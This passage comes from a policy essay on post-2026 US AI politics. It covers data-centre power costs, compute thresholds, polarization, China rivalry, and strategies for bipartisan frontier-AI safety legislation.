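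### Jobs, power bills and loss of control

Congress has limited time, and loss of control over AI competes for it with problems that affect voters sooner. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) said in August that AI was not a top issue for most voters, except through the link between data centres and electricity costs. If politicians follow voters' interest, they could spend two years on power bills and chatbots and never get to frontier models.

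The public's worries about AI mostly go together. About 80 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and Ortutay and Sanders reported that about the same share wanted it to protect workers, so at least about 60 per cent must want both. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about AI threatening human survival and 86 per cent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening them.

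Legislators' actions are better evidence than a poll. The Senate's rejection of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws is an example of how concern about one AI harm can make room for rules on another. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had announced a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that would have kept part of the ban. She backed out within a day and the ban collapsed, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. She objected that technology companies might exploit children and artists. She was not defending rules on catastrophic risk, but her change of mind left California free to pass a law on it two months later.

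California's legislators had time for more than one AI issue in 2025, passing the frontier safety law, a law on companion chatbots and the No Robo Bosses Act, which the governor vetoed. The example may not transfer to Congress, though, because a state legislature dominated by one party can move faster.

Remedies for everyday problems differ in how much they do about loss of control.

| Concern | Usual remedy | Likely effect on loss-of-control risk |
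|---|---|---|
| Power bills | Limits on data centres | Slows the growth of computing power, or moves it elsewhere |
| Children's chatbots | Age checks and liability | Small, unless liability covers every kind of harm |
| Jobs | Taxes on automation, worker protection | May slow adoption, but tests no models |
| AI-assisted hacking | Testing and incident reports | Direct, since the same tests can reveal models acting on their own |

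Crowding out is most likely at the end of the legislative process, if Trump will sign only one AI law. Party leaders would then have to choose between an audit system that few voters would notice and a measure on electricity or children that they could advertise. Investors seem to have expected data centres to be affected first. Technology shares fell sharply after the elections, which Irwin and colleagues attribute to fears of slower construction.

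Trahan wants Congress to begin with catastrophic risk, where she sees agreement between the parties, but not to stop there. She writes that Americans expect more than the prevention of a disaster and want to know whether they will still have a job in five years.

### Gaps in the rules

If one side leaves technical work to the other, the rules it writes when it gains power might not work as intended. The argument is plausible, but clear examples are scarce. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which Democrats passed and then replaced, is a possible example, but the public fight was over its legality and its burdens on business, and nobody has shown that the legislators who wrote it misunderstood AI.

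The use of computing power to define a frontier model is a better example of a gap. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold as Biden's order. A company that finds a more efficient training method can build a more capable model with less computing power and stay below the threshold. Governor Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed California's earlier bill, warning that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Experts helped with both documents, though, so ignorance didn't cause this gap. The threshold has a practical advantage, because a company can estimate a model's computing needs before training it, when nobody yet knows what it will be able to do. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year.

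The White House's testing framework has larger gaps, even though the White House consulted the companies that know most about frontier AI. Nobody involved in the process had a reason to look for those gaps. A party can therefore have plenty of expertise and still write poor rules if all its experts benefit from the gaps.

Expertise in computing doesn't solve legal problems. Obernolte, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Broadband Breakfast nevertheless asked whether courts might read "developer" too broadly in the bill and in Trahan's revision of it, and who would decide that a state's law is "more protective" than the federal one. For example, a federal law might require companies to report actual harm within 72 hours, while a state law allows 15 days but also requires reports of near misses. A company could then argue in court that the state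 law is weaker because its deadline is longer, and so no longer applies.

Nobody has systematically compared AI laws to see whether those written by less expert legislators contain more mistakes, so the claim that a hostile side would write technically worse rules remains a reasonable guess.

### Rivalry with China

Competition with China gives both parties a reason to fear slowing AI development, and gives Republicans a way to attack people who propose it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and potentially falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

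The public therefore disagrees less about the danger than about what to give up to avoid it. A voter can believe that AI might kill everyone and still oppose a pause, if she thinks China would build the same system less carefully.

Other polls found more support for caution. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that eight in ten voters told Fox News they favoured developing AI carefully, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China. That question was less explicit than Politico's that caution could mean falling behind China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* did state this risk, and in April 2026 a majority still chose stricter rules. The difference from Politico's result could come from the wording or from the five months between the two polls, when Trump spent more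 time telling his supporters that AI's critics were helping China.

Trahan says the China argument "has been debunked", because California's law has been in force since January and the state is still home to many of the world's leading AI companies. This is a fair answer to people who said that any rule would lose the race with China. It is weak evidence about stricter rules, because California's requirements cost companies far less than pausing a model would.

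Party division also makes a deal with China harder. An agreement to limit dangerous AI would require each country to give something up in return for a promise about the other's future conduct. After watching the US cancel one AI policy in 2025, a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to doubt that an American promise would outlast the next election. A treaty would be harder to undo, but it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so it would need votes from both parties.

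### The case for party competition

Conflict between parties can also produce laws. When both want credit on an issue, each has a reason to offer more than the other. In 1970 President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely Democratic challenger, competed to be the champion of clean air. Muskie strengthened his bill after critics accused him of weakness. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act with no votes against it, and Nixon signed it.

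In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters said that neither the administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough and that they wanted new regulations, according to *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026). Either party could therefore win credit on the issue. Democrats moved first, spending $4 million on advertisements about AI in four competitive House races, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026). *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that possible presidential candidates were also trying out the theme.

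The range of ideas under discussion has widened since the elections. Irwin and colleagues expect Congress to consider bans on new data centres, liability for developers and even bans on superintelligence, which the previous Congress would not have done. Trahan writes that the audits and transparency rules she proposed in July once seemed the best she could hope for, and are now the minimum.

Party competition may not fully explain this, because alarming events could have produced much of the same movement without it. Members of both parties sent the September letter before the elections, in response to the attack on Hugging Face and warnings from researchers. Trump, a Republican president whose party controlled Congress, issued his testing order even earlier.

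According to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), Democrats were also running advertisements about AI without an agreed position on it, and it was only after winning that one of their political groups began looking for ways to meet voters' concerns before 2028. A party without an agreed position is vulnerable to whichever faction or company first offers it a finished bill.

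The Clean Air Act passed because Nixon also wanted credit for it. Republicans could compete for credit on AI too, since many of their voters want rules. Or they could treat regulation as a Democratic cause and oppose it, as they did with limits on greenhouse gases. Obernolte's reaction to Trahan's revised bill will be an early sign. If he supports the power to pause models, other Republicans can follow him without appearing to give in to Democrats. If he doesn't, Democrats will have to find the four Republican senators they need for a bill that no longer has a Republican author.

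## Proposals for keeping both sides involved

A federal law on frontier AI will need some Republican votes in the Senate and, almost certainly, Trump's signature. Supporters of such a law disagree about how to get them. Some would keep AI safety out of party politics, or keep its details out of public view. Others expect AI safety to become a left-wing cause and want to work on the left. Still others would fund partisans on both sides.

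### Keeping AI safety non-partisan

For advocates of a non-partisan approach, the worst case is that opposing AI safety becomes part of Republican identity, so that safety rules last only until Republicans next take power. These advocates want prominent supporters in both parties, so that the issue isn't associated with only one. They also want to keep AI out of older disputes over race, immigration and capitalism, which means staying on civil terms with the AI ethics movement without merging with it. Some even ask safety researchers to stop giving opinions on unrelated subjects. They argue that an astronomer who had found an asteroid heading for Earth would be less convincing if she also kept debating housing.

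Advocates control only some of what makes legislators divide by party. They can choose how to define the problem and who presents it, and the Idaho bill on court algorithms, which passed after its sponsor dropped the issue of bias, suggests that such choices matter. But if they want compulsory tests or a power to block releases, they can't avoid proposing strict regulation, and they can't stop a president from telling his supporters what to think.

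Protecting the ozone layer is a popular precedent for bipartisan AI governance. In 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting the chemicals that destroy ozone, by 83 votes to none, with President Reagan's support. However, DuPont, the largest American manufacturer of those chemicals, had already accepted international limits and expected to sell substitutes. AI companies have no substitute for frontier models to sell, and some of their leaders have spent heavily to oppose regulation.

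Keeping a distance from other causes also has a price. *The current AI strategic landscape* sees a chance of a united front between AI ethics and AI safety, because safety advocates now worry about social problems they used to play down. California's frontier law had the backing of just such an alliance. A movement that talks only about catastrophe may also struggle to rouse anyone. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. (The test came before the alarming incidents of 2026, which may have changed the result.)

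Recruiting Republicans has gone reasonably well. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported in February 2026 that the safety network funded by Anthropic gave its first support to two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts. The series that published Trahan's case for Democratic rules also ran "Republicans can help America win the AI race safely", by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The title presents safety as part of beating China, which is easier for a Republican to defend than slowing AI development.

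### Passing bills quietly

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht recommends keeping some AI policy out of the public eye. Once an AI issue becomes salient, meaning that voters pay a lot of attention to it, Leicht argues that politicians attach it to whatever they were already campaigning on, and policy follows the public's mood about the economy or big business. Voters who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession may blame AI, and Congress may then act on the wrong problem.

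Leicht accepts that public attention is sometimes useful. A coalition can defeat a bad bill without agreeing on anything else, and large-scale redistribution would never pass without public pressure. Frontier safety is different because a rule that is nearly right can do harm. For example, a clumsy restriction on releasing models might encourage companies to keep their best systems for internal use, where outsiders can't examine them. Leicht would therefore let specialists and legislators from both parties settle such rules before voters take an interest.

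Political science offers some support for this. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described how small groups of specialists can run a policy area for years with little publicity, until somebody redefines the problem, attention surges and policy changes abruptly. Early state laws on AI also passed before most voters had heard of the subject.

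The 2026 elections have made it much harder to keep AI as a whole a low-profile political issue. Irwin and colleagues say that voters put AI on the agenda in those elections, and expect voters to judge in 2028 whether politicians did anything about it. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim's view that AI decided few votes is better supported, but politicians who believe the issue won them their seats will keep talking about it.

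Quiet compromise was already in trouble before November. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan in response to the June draft, which combined audits with a freeze on state laws. The advertisements linked pre-emption to murders and school shootings, and one ended with images of a vigil for dead children. They did not discuss whether the audits would make AI safer. Leicht thinks the draft would probably have failed anyway, but fears that other legislators will conclude that it is safer not to propose anything.

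The draft could not pass quietly because it would have pre-empted state laws that unions and child-safety groups had fought for. A bill that takes nothing from these groups has a better chance of escaping notice. Congress could give the federal testing unit more money or protect whistleblowers without starting a national argument. A power to pause models is unlikely to pass as quietly, because the companies would notice it.

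Even a bill that attracts little attention needs legislators who understand it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). That is about 7 per cent of the 535 voting members. A few well-placed members can write a technical clause and persuade colleagues to trust them, but a law that powerful companies oppose needs people willing to accept political damage to support it.

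Leicht admits being troubled by the democratic objection, but answers that representatives are entitled to attempt a solution and let voters judge it afterwards. The White House's secret testing framework, which companies helped to edit, shows the weakness of this answer. If Congress works the same way, low public attention could leave the industry as the best-informed party involved.

Leicht also concedes that safety advocates have good reason to seek publicity if companies refuse every compromise, and advises the industry to make a deal before populists impose a worse one. That warning should matter more now that Democrats are about to control Congress.

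### Working on the left

Some safety advocates think they have very little say over which party adopts their cause. They argue that Trump and many of the industry's richest investors have chosen a side, so opposition to AI will gather on the left, which already distrusts large companies and likes regulation. They also argue that if safety advocates stay out of that movement, people less concerned about loss of control will lead it.

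*The current AI strategic landscape* describes a division between left and right as almost certain, but still suggests ways to interest right-wingers. Events in 2026 fit much of this forecast, though the outcome was not inevitable, since Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats as recently as 2023.

Dean Ball, who helped to write AI policy in Trump's White House, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that people worried about AI doom are "more at home on the political right". In his view, AI ethics campaigners on the left can't accept that AI will be powerful, because accepting this would mean believing that Big Tech was about to do something meaningful. This may describe some academics, but not Sanders, Wiener, Bores or Trahan, who all take the technology seriously.

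A stronger objection to working only on the left is that Democrats can't pass a law on their own while Trump is president. Some advocates add that if the left will oppose AI anyway, extra effort is better spent on the right. That doesn't follow, because Democrats haven't agreed on what they want. Safety advocates could add a great deal by helping Democrats write an audit rule that works, even if persuading them to distrust AI companies may add little.

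### Backing partisans on both sides

Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that when a partisan politician adopts a popular cause, the politician looks better and the cause doesn't look worse. He would therefore support groups with large partisan audiences on both the left and the right. He offers four examples, which vary in strength.

Lovely's first two examples are Trump's retreats over tariffs and over the federal immigration enforcement operation in Minneapolis, both of which followed fierce partisan criticism. In both cases, pressure also came from outside the Democratic Party. When Trump paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025, investors had been selling government bonds, and he said he had been watching the bond market. In Minneapolis, federal agents had killed two residents, and some Republicans had joined the criticism.

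Lovely's border example is stronger. He notes that Republican attacks on President Biden's border policy did not make Biden want a looser one. In June 2024 Biden tightened the rules on asylum, moving towards his opponents on an issue where the public preferred their position.

Lovely's last example is Flock cameras, which read the number plates of passing cars. When Sanders opposed them, many right-wingers wrote on social media that they disliked him but agreed. This shows that some people can separate an opinion from the person who holds it. But people who post about politics are an unusual group, and nobody counted those who supported the cameras because Sanders opposed them.

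AI safety advocates need votes from the opposing party to pass a bill in the Senate, a problem that none of the four examples involves. Gun control offers a less encouraging precedent. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans, including most Republicans, supported background checks on more gun buyers. A proposal to require them needed 60 votes in the Senate and got 54, only four of them from Republicans. Pat Toomey, its Republican co-sponsor, said afterwards that some of his colleagues had not wanted to be seen helping President Obama.

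Voters may be more flexible than senators, as Toscano and Stone's experiment on liability for harm to children suggested. So there is fair evidence that a popular AI policy can appeal across party lines, but much less evidence that opposing politicians will vote for it.

Trump's sensitivity to markets also makes a slowdown harder to achieve. Halting frontier AI would alarm investors, whereas he could calm them by retreating on tariffs. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the Democrats' victory, according to Smith. Lovely acknowledges that it will be extremely hard to get Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market.

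Lovely expects few groups to refuse money from a donor who also supports the other side, since corporations routinely give to both parties. He makes an exception for famously partisan donors, such as George Soros. Anthropic could become another exception, given its quarrel with the Trump administration. If a Republican takes the company's money, opponents may talk about the donor instead of the policy.

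Leicht proposes having many separate safety groups, each with its own donors and its own way of explaining the issue. A national-security conservative could then work with a group that explains it in terms he shares, and a left-wing populist could avoid any group with ties to AI companies. This would also give the industry's super PACs a less obvious target. In New York, the two largest networks spent heavily fighting over Bores, and Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won. Leicht reports that such fights have frightened other candidates away from the subject of AI.

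More groups would mean more disagreement about what to ask for. Leicht welcomes this because nobody yet knows which safety policy is best, and a united movement could get the wrong one passed.

### Religious and populist conservatives

Many conservatives became interested in AI independently of the safety movement. The 2025 National Conservatism Conference focused heavily on AI, and Senator Hawley spoke there about the threat to working people. Religious and populist conservatives tend to worry about chatbots that imitate lovers, technologists who want to remake human beings, and rule by unelected executives.

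Bracy describes a conference she attended in New Orleans, where the Future of Life Institute brought together people from left to right, a range it called the "Bernie-to-Bannon" continuum. The guests included religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children AI had harmed. Bracy had never met 97 per cent of them. Over two days they wrote a Pro-Human AI Declaration, which connects limits on corporate power with protection of the family. She left wondering why she hadn't known that these people and their organisations existed.

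The organisers had invited people who already shared their values on AI, so the participants' agreement is weak evidence about conservatives in general. Joint action is better evidence. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes the AI backlash as creating unlikely allies across the country. The Senate's vote against a ban on state AI laws had already shown that such allies could block a measure together.

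Some safety advocates doubt that the alliance can go much further. Few of the conservatives' complaints are about models possibly escaping human control, and nationalists who dislike international bodies may not support a treaty with China to limit AI. Others reply that allies need to agree only on the immediate task. That approach works better for stopping a bill than for writing one, because each ally wants different terms. Leicht expects that the unions, child-safety groups and populists who defeated the ban would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier safety.

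### What the left could offer

Bracy, Douthat, Ball and Bores each want the left to offer more than opposition to AI. Most of their proposals would give people who dislike the industry a reason to study the technology, though not all would bring the parties together.

Bracy thinks that left-wing campaigners talk too much about governance and too little about how AI changes people's lives. Phrases like "surveillance capitalism" don't interest most people, she writes, while conservatives talk about children, relationships and the dignity of work. She wants the left to keep criticising corporate power but connect that criticism to those experiences, and to describe a future with AI that an ordinary person might want. The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* supports her choice of subjects, but it doesn't show that people moved by a story about a child will support testing frontier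 models.

Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist for The New York Times, asks the left to choose between defending human jobs, even inefficient ones, and taxing the wealth that AI creates to pay everyone an income. He expects the defence of jobs to become a defence of unionised public employees, but he sees a nobler version in which people stay involved in decisions so that they keep political power and have some protection against a rogue AI. The tax-funded income may look easier because some technology executives say they like the idea. Sam Altman has funded an experiment with a basic income, and Elon Musk has promised a "universal high income". Douthat wonders whether they would still support it if they were actually taxed.

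This choice affects long-term risk because workers can pressure a government or company by striking, while people who live on a state payment have no labour to withdraw. If the left chose the income, it would need another way to stop power from concentrating in very few hands.

Douthat also asks whether the left will defend the special value of human beings over machines. If it does, it will have common ground with religious conservatives, although the two groups may give quite different reasons for the same belief.

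Ball offered more practical advice, telling Kagan-Kans that the left needs "a state that's good at doing things" and should ask how AI can help the government deliver public services. Several people closer to the left agree. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How to build progressive public services with data science and artificial intelligence* proposes gathering Britain's scattered government experts into one centre to help front-line services. Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) argues that the failures of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, should not put people off using AI in government. A different administration could have required a public account of how each government use of AI would respect civil rights, as Canada does.

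Governments can also introduce new technology badly. The Fabian Society, a British left-wing think tank, argues that a national health computer programme, which ran from 2002 to 2011 and cost more than £10 billion, failed because the government did not consult patients or staff. Only 30 per cent of Britons trust their government to use AI safely, so another failure would be damaging. But officials who buy and test AI systems probably learn to ask companies better questions, which would help a government write rules for those companies.

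Bores would use the AI industry's demand for electricity to benefit the public. He told Kagan-Kans that AI companies have almost unlimited money to invest in power, but they buy it from old coal and oil plants because approval is quicker than for connecting a renewable source. If the government made the clean option faster, companies could pay for improvements the grid needs anyway.

There is some evidence that technology companies would pay for the energy and grid upgrades their data centres need. Route Fifty's *Data centers are straining the grid* (2026) describes an agreement in Minnesota under which Google is paying for grid upgrades for its data centres and for wind, solar and battery projects that are part of a plan to add 1,900 megawatts of clean energy. Politicians in both parties also want the companies to pay, but MeriTalk's *Schiff unveils bill to rein in data center energy use*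 reports that they disagree about how.

| Proposal | What companies would do | Connection to the grid | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Pay for their electricity and negotiate special rates | No promise of faster access | No |
| State charges on large users | Pay more to cover the cost of supplying them | Varies by state | Yes, where adopted |
| GRID Savings Act (Heinrich, Democrat) | Pay for certain upgrades | Faster, in return for paying | If passed |
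| GRID Act (Hawley, Republican, and Blumenthal, Democrat) | Pay for their own power | Closed to new data centres | If passed |

Senator Martin Heinrich's bill is the closest to Bores's idea. A summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee says the bill would apply to users of at least 150 megawatts, and calls the companies' pledge to Trump "just a promise". Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge* reports that the bill would also create a quicker way to connect to the grid for companies that fund the upgrades. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would instead keep new data centres off the grid, so support from both parties doesn't guarantee that a proposal will help companies build.

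Bores's plan assumes that voters will accept data centres on better terms. Many of the towns that voted in November chose bans, and cheaper electricity would not satisfy people who object to the noise or the loss of farmland. The bargain may have a better chance in Congress. E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* reports that Heinrich promised to make his bill a top priority if he became chairman of the energy committee. The Democrats' victory puts him in line for the post in January.
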